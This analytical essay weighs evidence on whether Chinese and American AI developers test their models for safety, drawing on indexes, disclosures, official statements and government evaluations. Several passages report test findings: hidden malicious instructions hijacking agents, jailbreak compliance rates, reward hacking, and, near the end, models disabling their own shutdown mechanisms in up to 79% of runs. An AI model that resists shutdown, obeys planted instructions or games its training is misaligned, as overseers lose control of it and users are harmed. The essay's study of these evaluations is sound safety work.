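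The Future of Life Institute (2025) applied one standard to seven companies from different countries. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four companies did not, and they included the American companies Meta and xAI as well as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. American companies were therefore in both groups.

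The other study, the AI Agent Index, covers 30 leading AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or sending email), built mainly in the United States and China. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers published agent-specific system cards for only four of them. Some of the other 26 may run on models that have long system cards. A developer can therefore look open or secretive depending on whether the researcher counts models or products, which is another reason not to compare percentages from different studies.

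### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute graded Chinese and American companies side by side in its July 2026 index. These are the overall grades and the grades in the two areas most relevant to published testing.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
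| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No |

All three Chinese companies, and none of the American ones, failed on risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute says this area covers assessments that companies have carried out, not ones they have only promised. But according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, supplemented by the survey. The F grades are therefore partly another measure of the companies' silence, and an assessor who treats them and the SemiAnalysis count as separate evidence is largely counting the same thing twice.

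Declining to answer the survey also lowers a grade directly, because responding is one of the ten indicators under information sharing. Others include signing the Seoul commitments, reporting to a G7 process and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could test its models thoroughly and still do badly on all of these, particularly if it is Chinese and sees little reason to join Western schemes. Axios notes that the institute itself has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

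Still, refusing the survey doesn't explain the low Chinese grades. Z.ai answered and Alibaba didn't, yet they received the same grades in both areas and almost identical overall scores (0.88 and 0.87 out of 4.3). Z.ai had a chance to describe tests that outsiders hadn't seen, so its F is slightly better evidence of limited testing than Alibaba's. The difference is small because 16 of the survey's 34 questions were about whistleblowing and only six were about outside testing before release.

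The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and by mid-August Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The announcement was also good advertising, since Z.ai was telling customers that its model could compete with one of Anthropic's best. MiniMax's disclosure about M4 also doubles as advertising. Companies have a commercial reason to publish alarming results about hacking, but not about, say, a model that deceives its users.

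### The shortage of outside testing

An outside tester can reduce the need to trust the developer, but few testers get access before release, and those who do can't always speak freely. According to a November 2025 account by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's testers worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed the company's approval to publish anything from the period before release. OpenAI also had the final say over which findings went into its system card. Once the model was public, the testers could test that version independently and publish without approval. METR, one of the testers, published its full report.

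These terms could allow a company to withhold an outsider's bad finding. Brundage and colleagues made a similar complaint in January 2026 about public test information in general. OpenAI's outside tests also finished after many of its staff had begun using the model, which is early enough to protect the public from a dangerous product but too late to catch a model that causes harm inside the company.

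An assessor in Beijing therefore can't assume that an American system card contains everything the testers found. An assessor in Washington has even less published information about most Chinese models, but can fill some of the gaps by downloading and testing them. When CAISI, which tests models for the American government, examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it noted that the developer had reported no results on agent security. CAISI therefore ran its own tests, hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether the model would obey them. The results can't show whether Z.ai had already run similar tests.

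### Why a company might say nothing

Companies may stay silent for at least five reasons, and more than one can apply to the same company. Each leads an assessor to expect something different.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| It ran no tests | Outsiders keep finding faults that a basic test would have caught. When somebody asks for results, the company has none from before the launch. |
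| It tested privately | The model already resists some obvious attacks. The company can produce dated results soon after a customer, journal or regulator asks. |
| It showed the tests only to regulators | Testing is thorough where regulators demand it and thin elsewhere. |
| It feared legal or commercial harm | Flattering results appear and embarrassing ones don't. The company publishes more where the law requires it. |
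| Its peers don't publish such things | Careful and careless companies in the same country are about equally silent, and publication spreads quickly once a few leaders start. |

The evidence on Chinese companies counts against some of these explanations more than others. Beijing's binding rules mainly target content, so an assessor who thinks companies reported their tests only to regulators should expect plenty of unpublished testing for political content and much less for weapons or loss of control. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework mentions models that deceive their testers or escape from a sandbox, but SecurityLab says the framework sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. Some companies may have shown regulators dangerous-capability tests anyway, but no known rule would have required all nine to do so.

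Fear of embarrassment is also a poor explanation by itself. A company that tested every model and hid only the bad results would still have many good ones to show, but 813 releases came with no results, good or bad. However, once a company has published good results for four models, readers will wonder about the fifth, so a cautious legal department might prefer to publish nothing, which would produce the same record as no testing.

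Custom explains more of the silence, but it has to be a custom specific to safety, because Chinese developers are not secretive in general. DeepSeek has described its training methods in more detail than most American companies do. A team might see safety testing as paperwork for the compliance department and not think to include it in a technical paper. If so, publication should increase once customers and competitors begin to expect it. GLM-5.3, M4 and DeepSeek's new policy, all within four months, fit that prediction. They would also fit a sudden start to testing after models became good enough at hacking to frighten their developers.

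The delay in publishing is equally hard to interpret. A median of 42 days is long enough for a company to run a set of tests from scratch after launch, but it is also a normal time to spend writing up tests finished beforehand. Companies could show which happened by publishing the dates of the test runs, which would take almost no effort.

### Did DeepSeek test in private?

The claim that DeepSeek privately tested its models for frontier risks is anonymous, so nobody would have to answer for it if it were false. Somebody close to the company would have a reason to pass it on whether it were true or DeepSeek merely wanted to look responsible while regulators were paying attention. But the claim names specific dangers, such as self-replication, so later evidence could confirm it or count against it.

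Transformer's criticism of the V3.2 release appears to contradict the claim. But a critic who infers a lack of testing because no results were published is interpreting the same absence of information as everyone else.

Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, published in *Nature* in September 2025. The supplementary material reports safety results on public and in-house benchmarks, in many languages and under jailbreak attacks. DeepSeek judged the model's safety to be moderate without external risk controls, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with them. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives.

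According to an editorial in *Nature*, DeepSeek added the section on how it had evaluated the model after peer reviewers pointed out a lack of information about safety tests. So at least one long silence ended when reviewers with influence over the company raised the matter directly. This is consistent with DeepSeek having tested privately or having a custom of not publishing, and it shows that the company was willing to disclose at least one unflattering result.

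The paper doesn't confirm the anonymous claim. R1 had been available to download since January 2025, eight months before the paper came out, and the tests could have taken place at any point before the final draft. The tests mostly measured whether the model would produce harmful or biased answers. A self-replication test instead gives the model tools and checks whether it can copy itself to another computer. DeepSeek could strengthen the claim by publishing dated results from those older tests, perhaps as a baseline in the model cards its new policy requires.

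### When silence is strong evidence

Restaurants must display their food hygiene rating in Wales but not in England. If a Welsh restaurant has no sticker, the owner is breaking the law, probably to hide a bad score. In England, a missing sticker is less damning but still a little suspicious, because a good score attracts customers and the sticker is free. In a country with no ratings, diners could learn nothing about a kitchen from the lack of a sticker.

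The difference is how often a clean restaurant would have a bare window, and an AI developer's silence can be judged the same way. Let *c* be the probability that a careful developer would stay silent in a given situation. A careless developer's probability of silence is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio of silence (careless to careful) is at most 1/*c*. If careful developers stay silent nine times out of ten, the ratio is at most about 1.1, and silence is nearly worthless as evidence of carelessness. If they stay silent only one time in twenty, the ratio could be as high as 20.

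This limit is a problem for anyone who uses the SemiAnalysis count to show that Chinese developers are careless. Suppose careful developers made 20% of the 857 releases, or about 171. SemiAnalysis found some kind of disclosure for at most 44 releases. Even if all 44 came from careful developers, those developers would have disclosed nothing about the other 127, or 74% of their releases. The ratio could then be no higher than about 1.3. If careful developers instead made only 5% of the releases, or about 43, they might have disclosed something every time, and silence would be strong evidence of carelessness. The count can't show which case is closer to the truth. An assessor who treats silence as strong evidence has already assumed that careful Chinese developers are rare, which the count was supposed to help test.

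A company's silence deserves more weight when there was a specific reason to expect publication. The company may have promised to publish, or done so for earlier models of the same importance. Someone influential enough that a careful company would have wanted to answer may have asked it directly. It is also more suspicious to advertise a model's hacking skills and publish no test of how criminals could use them than to say nothing about a small translation model.

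By this standard, Anthropic would arouse strong suspicion if it released its next flagship model without a system card. DeepSeek's silence about most of its models before December 2026 is weak evidence, because nearly all its Chinese competitors were silent too and it had never promised to publish results. Its new policy changes that, so a missing summary in the next model card would count heavily against it. The same rule applies to governments. An assessor in Beijing has more reason to worry about the American testing centre, which stopped publishing research in 2026, than about an agency that never published any. The assessor would still need to consider whether the centre had stopped testing or had only been ordered to keep quiet.

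## Weighing what researchers, executives and officials say

A landlord tells prospective tenants that the boiler in his flat is safe, but when his daughter thinks of moving in, he tells her to wait until an engineer has checked it. His advice to her is better evidence about the boiler, because he had nothing to gain by alarming her and didn't expect the tenants to hear it. Statements about AI risk also differ in what the speaker stands to gain and who the speaker expects to hear them, and an assessor can use six tests to weigh them.

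| Test | A statement of concern about AI risk is better evidence when |
|---|---|
| Audience | the speaker was addressing colleagues or the public at home, not foreigners who wanted reassurance |
| Language | it appeared in the speaker's own language, and any English version matches |
| Cost | it annoyed superiors, investors or customers, or committed the speaker to spending money |
| Publicity | the speaker didn't expect outsiders to hear it |
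| Conduct | money, staff or delayed releases followed |
| Influence | the speaker can order a test or stop a release |

To judge whether a speaker meant a statement, it helps to consider its audience, its language, how public it was and what the speaker stood to lose by making it. The speaker's conduct and influence help to show whether the statement has anything to do with safety practice, since a professor may be sincerely frightened of a model and have no say in its release.

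### Scientists writing for readers at home

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three prominent scientists and finds it unlikely that Chinese talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners, as some foreign sceptics suspect it is. Most of the sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches that were given to audiences in China and not promoted abroad, so they would have been a poor way to mislead foreigners. The scientists avoid contradicting the Communist Party, but they have a good deal of freedom on questions where the leadership hasn't settled on a view.

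Two of the three differ in conduct. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. He has also called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development. But according to Logogram, his academy has not become a major producer of safety research. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate. His laboratory produces much of China's best work on dangerous-capability evaluations. Someone who read only their speeches might have expected more safety work from Huang, because he backed a pause.

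The third scientist, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, helped found the field of AI in China. He warned in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so his warnings may be good for business. They may still be sincere, but they don't meet the test of going against the speaker's own interests.

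None of the three decides what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases. Zhou is best placed to influence those decisions because he chairs an AI safety group at TC260, the national standards committee. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* lists his vice-chairs, who come from bodies such as CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. If regulators enforce the standards the group helps write, Zhou's opinions could affect every Chinese developer.

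### Statements made with foreigners in mind

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who issued joint statements in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. The Beijing statement proposed red lines against systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, called on states to support independent audits and research into verifying safety claims. It also proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains.

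These statements are partly meant for foreign governments, and a scientist risks little by signing one, but they are specific enough to check. Neither China nor the United States has written the Venice proposal into national law, so judged by their conduct, the governments have not followed their scientists. The signatures also reveal very little about companies. Chinese officials can't learn how xAI tests its models from the signature of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer based in Canada, and American officials can't learn about DeepSeek from that of Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner.

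The China AI Safety and Development Association took little effort to set up, although founding an organisation usually takes more effort than signing a statement. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a coalition of existing institutions, and Singer and colleagues found that its phone number and address were at Tsinghua University. Its Chinese name is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety.

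Singer and colleagues believe that the experts involved are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a role in global discussions. Before the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, they said the test would be whether China's leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety there and whether concrete commitments followed. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, and the conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals. How anyone would carry out the plan remained unclear. The association's founding had won the experts a bigger audience, but it was still poor evidence that anyone was testing more models.

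### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and misuse, while AI security means protecting the systems themselves from attack. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by Concordia AI, makes this distinction and translates the word as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* uses the same translation. A translator who picks only one word can make a statement about security look like one about safety, or the reverse.

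The word "safety" can make Chinese and Western concerns look more alike than they are. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, makes this complaint about Western readings of the December 2024 industry pledge. Ten of the 17 companies that signed it also contributed to a government standard on *anquan* (safety) for generative AI. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. One set of sample questions treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. A company could therefore truthfully report heavy spending on *anquan* even if most of the money went to political censorship.

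The word "security" in a translated Chinese speech can hide a concern that Western safety researchers would recognise. When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in July 2026, he asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), translates the word as "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety". "Safety" fits better because Xi had just asked how people should get along with thinking machines. A reader of the official version could easily have thought he was worried about protecting the state.

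The official English also strengthened another line by saying that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In a note, *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan 2026) quotes the standard Chinese formula, which gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. English readers saw a commitment to safety in a line that Chinese officials read as a familiar balance between two goals.

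Chinese readers can have the opposite problem. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, a Chinese translator could have kept the same name. In both languages, it is safer to ask what harm the speaker describes and what test would detect it than to rely on the word itself.

### Xi Jinping on human control

Xi also told the conference that AI must always be under human control. Sheehan traces this wording to a 2021 ethics document, and Xi's own Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it two years later. At the end of the speech, Xi spoke of AI's "staggering speed" and the need to keep refining measures against "loss of control". Sheehan considers this language unusually strong, but warns that Chinese officials use "loss of control" in several senses, including industrial systems going wrong. They have also long used the related word "controllable" to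 refer to the state's control over technology.

Much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries and foreign businesses, which makes it weaker evidence on the test of audience. But nine days earlier, Xi had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" in a speech to Chinese scientists, according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he repeated the point about human control in a September visit to Washington. If he had only wanted to reassure foreigners, he would have had little reason to warn his own scientists. Together, the speeches are fairly good evidence that he sees AI as dangerous in some way, though they don't show which dangers he has in mind.

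Xi easily passes the test of influence. For about six months in 2023, his government didn't let Chinese companies launch their competitors to ChatGPT while officials wrote the standards, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode based on a two-week visit. Sheehan says Chinese officials and researchers use Xi's words to win regulatory fights and research grants, so a vague sentence from him can have practical effects.

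The evidence of conduct is weaker. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" in the same month that Xi visited Washington. Xi's remarks make future Chinese rules on loss of control more likely, but they are weak evidence that companies already test for it.

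An assessor in Beijing would also go wrong by judging American companies from American politicians' speeches. An episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution describes Xi as much more cautious about AI than Vice President J.D. Vance was in a speech in Europe, but rates OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards as stronger than those of any Chinese company. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, but the episode cites a similar ranking by Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing.

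### What DeepSeek's founder told investors

In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held a four-hour closed meeting with investors, and minutes of it spread online in July. As ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes the minutes, Liang called artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, the company's "main quest", and AGI's dangers never came up.

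If the minutes are genuine, they rate higher than any of the speeches on publicity and influence combined, because Liang runs the company and did not expect outsiders to read his words. The minutes also quote him as saying that DeepSeek can get some "noncompliant chips", which a chief executive is unlikely to say for publicity.

In a report carried by Fortune (2026), Bloomberg said it had not verified the posts. According to people familiar with the matter, DeepSeek then told some investors that they would not be signing their agreements as expected, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. Delaying a funding round is expensive, so this reaction makes it more likely that the minutes are broadly genuine, although a distorted account might have angered him just as much.

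Even so, the lack of any discussion of danger is only weak evidence that Liang is careless. The investors asked most about training models on Chinese chips, and minutes taken for investors would mainly record what affected the investment. Suppose a careless founder would fail to mention AGI's dangers in 90% of such meetings, and a careful one in 60%. These figures are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise an even chance that Liang is careless to only 60%.

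*Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* reports that in 2025 a senior DeepSeek executive warned that AI could take over the rest of human work within 10 to 20 years, and said technology companies should then act as society's "defender". Contrasting his remarks with the minutes doesn't show that DeepSeek is concerned in public but indifferent in private, because an employee's worries about unemployment don't show what Liang thinks about losing control of AI. DeepSeek's December policy is better evidence of Liang's view, because it names loss of control and sets out what the company must do about it.

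### Relying on American safety work

Chinese companies may also say little about alignment because they expect others to do the research. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He says they think American laboratories are dealing with the hard problems of alignment and security, and that the Chinese ones can "piggyback on that work".

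This is an outside analyst's view of what companies think, and he names no executive who has said it. But it is plausible. According to Cognitive Revolution, one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety every day and writes a report on them. Such a report would be useful to a company that planned to copy American methods, but also to one that did its own research and wanted to keep up.

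A developer can be careful while relying on other people's safety research, just as a builder can put up a safe house by following the fire code without doing any research on fire. But a Chinese developer that borrows an American training method must still apply it to its own model and check that it worked, because tests of Claude can't show how DeepSeek's model behaves. It also can't borrow what American companies keep secret. If Chorzempa is right, an assessor should expect few original alignment papers from Chinese companies and should look instead for signs that they use other people's research.

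### What safety papers can show

Research papers are also a kind of statement, and Chinese researchers are publishing many more of them on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI's July 2026 report counted 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Comparing two single months could be misleading, but the longer trend is clearly upward. Concordia AI's 2024 report found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that.

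Concordia AI counts AI safety papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and mostly leaves out work on smaller models. The number rose by nearly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This doesn't show whether safety grew as a share of Chinese AI research, because the total number of Chinese AI papers may have grown just as fast.

The papers are good evidence that people in China work on these problems. Cognitive Revolution lists several that closely resemble Western research, on subjects such as self-replication and models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. China therefore has people who know how to run demanding safety tests.

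Published safety research doesn't show whether companies use its methods. A professor can publish a way to detect deception in a model without any company trying it. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI identified, 20 are at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. A company's name on a paper also doesn't always show where the research was done. In 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* left ByteDance off its map of Chinese safety groups because staff in the United States had done the relevant research.

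The same limits apply to American research. A Berkeley professor's paper on alignment doesn't show that Meta used the method. A report that a company has hired safety staff is more useful than another rise in the monthly total. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter carried such a report in October 2026, when it covered ByteDance's new safety department. The next question is whether the department can delay a release.

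### How scientists found a hidden nuclear accident

Research papers can reveal secrets that their authors never meant to tell foreigners. In 1957 an underground explosion at a nuclear waste store near Kyshtym, in the Urals, contaminated a large area, and the Soviet authorities kept it quiet. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in Britain, described the disaster in 1976, but many Western experts didn't believe him. According to Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland*, the CIA said there had been only a minor accident, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the theory "a figment of the imagination". The chairman had his own reasons for wanting people to think nuclear waste was safe.

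*Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts how Medvedev looked for evidence of the accident in the work of Soviet ecologists. He reasoned that they would not have passed up the chance to study a vast contaminated landscape. If the accident had happened, their research should be in the open scientific journals, even if they could not mention the cause. He found more than 100 articles on the effects of supposedly "artificial" contamination in lakes, fields and forests.

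Ecologists who don't mention an accident in a paper still have to report some data, which can reveal it. If they caught hundreds of large fish, the lake must have been big enough to support them. The plants and animals they name narrow down the region, and the mixture of radioactive substances gives clues to the date. The contamination was probably accidental, because nobody would deliberately pollute so much land and water for an experiment.

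Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, then did their own analysis, relying mainly on the Soviet ecology papers. They concluded in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (*Science*, 1980) that the accident appeared to be confirmed. They dated it to the winter of 1957 to 1958 and estimated that the contaminated zone held between 100,000 and one million curies of strontium-90, a long-lived radioactive substance. They estimated that the accident happened within 50 kilometres of the city of Kasli, as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*.

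The papers were much less helpful about the cause. An editor's note to *Russian Kyshtym incident*, a later article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, listed five proposed explanations, including an explosion in a fuel reprocessing plant and fallout from weapons tests.

The inference worked because several conditions held at once:

- The accident left physical traces that lasted for decades.
- Soviet scientists had reasons to study the traces, and the censors let them publish their measurements.
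- There were enough papers for readers to check one against another.
- Foreign experts understood the science and had a specific claim to test.

These conditions rarely hold for AI safety practice. A skipped test leaves nothing to measure, and a company can stop its staff from publishing. The closest equivalent is a detail that a developer publishes for another purpose. In October 2026, for example, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on the score used to train it. Reward hacking makes a product worse, so a developer may describe its remedy to explain how it built a better model, and so reveal some of its alignment work.

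## Testing the rival's models

An assessor can test a rival's model without the rival's help, so test results depend less than other evidence on what the rival chooses to disclose. But the assessor wants to know how carefully the company worked on the model, and the tests measure only the model itself. A bad result can have causes other than careless safety work.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

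A tester has little control over a hosted model. The company can replace the model, change its filters or read the test questions. When the service refuses a request, the tester often can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter.

Downloaded weights are a fixed copy that the tester can run in private, as often as necessary. The tester can also remove the model's refusals to see what a criminal could get from it. But testing the weights doesn't show how the company's own service behaves.

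For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, using versions unavailable to the public that lacked system-level safeguards, to measure the most those models could do.

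### From the model's behaviour to the developer's practice

Suppose a dog bites a postman, and the neighbours conclude that its owner never bothered to train it. They assume that the dog often bites, but the postman may have trodden on its tail. They also assume that the owner's training explains the biting, but the dog may have picked up the habit in a previous home. Finally, they assume that bad training means a lazy owner, but he may have paid for months of classes that didn't work.

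An assessor who judges an AI company by its model makes the same three inferences:

1. **From the test result to the model's usual behaviour.** This fails if the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it, or if the test was unlike normal use.
2. **From the behaviour to the model's training.** This fails if the tester left out safeguards that the company normally uses. It can also fail if the model picked up the behaviour from another company's model.
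3. **From the training to the developer's practice.** This fails if the developer worked hard on the problem and its methods didn't solve it.

Uncertainty at any of these steps moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose 80% of careless developers and 40% of careful ones produce a model with a certain fault. If a test detected the fault perfectly, a failed test would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But suppose the test catches only 90% of faulty models and wrongly fails 30% of sound ones. A careless developer's model then fails with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and a careful developer's with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. The ratio drops to about 1.4, so a failed test would raise a 50% probability of carelessness to only 59%.

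The first step is most reliable for tests of capability, because a model that keeps solving hard problems can clearly solve them. It is much less reliable for tests of whether a model would deceive people or resist control. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent".

### The US government's tests

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models. But agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests,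 compared with 8% for the American models.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that American developers had done more effective work against jailbreaks, though some of the difference may come from safeguards around the hosted American models. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI also publishes, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models.

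The GLM-5.2 results, ten months later, were more mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded against the model. It held out longer against tailored attacks than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

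CAISI ran these safeguard tests on American models with all their usual protections, including filters for particular dangers. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added protections. This made sense for CAISI's purpose, because people who download a Chinese model get it in that form. But the comparison is a poor measure of developers' effort, because it includes OpenAI's filters and leaves out any that Z.ai uses. CAISI warns that tests of the companies' own services might give different results.

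Comparing the Chinese models with each other avoids this problem, because CAISI tested all of them without added protections. Z.ai did fairly well on hijacking in that comparison. An assessor who relied only on Z.ai's F for risk assessment in the July index would have missed signs that the company had worked on at least one kind of attack.

### How capability changes the picture

More capable models are more dangerous if their safeguards fail, so a test of a model's capability can be mistaken for a test of how careful its developer is. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive hacking operations.

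K3 was still well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In a test built on 41 real software flaws, K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the leading models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

A careful developer might put weaker safeguards on a model that can't do much damage. By mid-2026 this reason applied less and less to Moonshot, because K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once given initial access and told to attack. The simulation had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

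The reverse mistake is to treat a model's weakness as evidence of its developer's care. A model may fail to copy itself to another computer because its developer trained it not to, or because it lacks the ability. Lack of ability will no longer prevent copying once the developer releases a sufficiently capable model.

### Testers with a stake in the result

The Trump administration had commercial and political reasons to want DeepSeek to do badly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, responded to the 2025 results by claiming that "American AI dominates", and he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A former State Department official argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the United States should publish more tests of Chinese models and use the results to justify restricting them.

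The former official also recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. A government with a stake in the results can therefore mislead people even with accurate numbers, by choosing which models to test and when to publish. A reader in Beijing has reason to ask which American models CAISI has tested without publishing the results.

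Still, CAISI's bias can't explain everything, because it published both good and bad findings about GLM-5.2. Concordia AI, a tester with very different interests, also found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek had paid it to assess V4 Pro, and determined attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The two organisations used different tests on different models, but neither seems likely to have invented the weakness.

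Developers have a stake in the results as well. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to American models about eight months old, on benchmarks CAISI had chosen in advance. These were tests of capability, but a company that picks flattering benchmarks for a product launch may do the same with its safety results.

Testers also disagree about what counts as unsafe. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a Chinese research institute's review, which found that Chinese evaluations focus more on whether models comply with Chinese laws and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. Each government can fail the other's models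 on political grounds, but such a failure is very little evidence of whether the developer tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

### Will the model let people switch it off?

Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published in November 2026, is the most detailed public test of a Chinese model for loss of control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report with 36 evaluations: 16 of capability, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia AI compared the August version of V4 Pro with its April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

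V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12% with them, so a tester who ran only the downloaded weights would have seen the higher rate.

A month earlier another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had run 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek gave the group no money or special access. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model, when warned that shutdown was imminent, disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

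American models have also resisted shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes experiments in which researchers gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

| Model | Condition | Runs in which it interfered with shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No external guardrails | 40% |
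| DeepSeek V4 Pro | External guardrails on | 12% |
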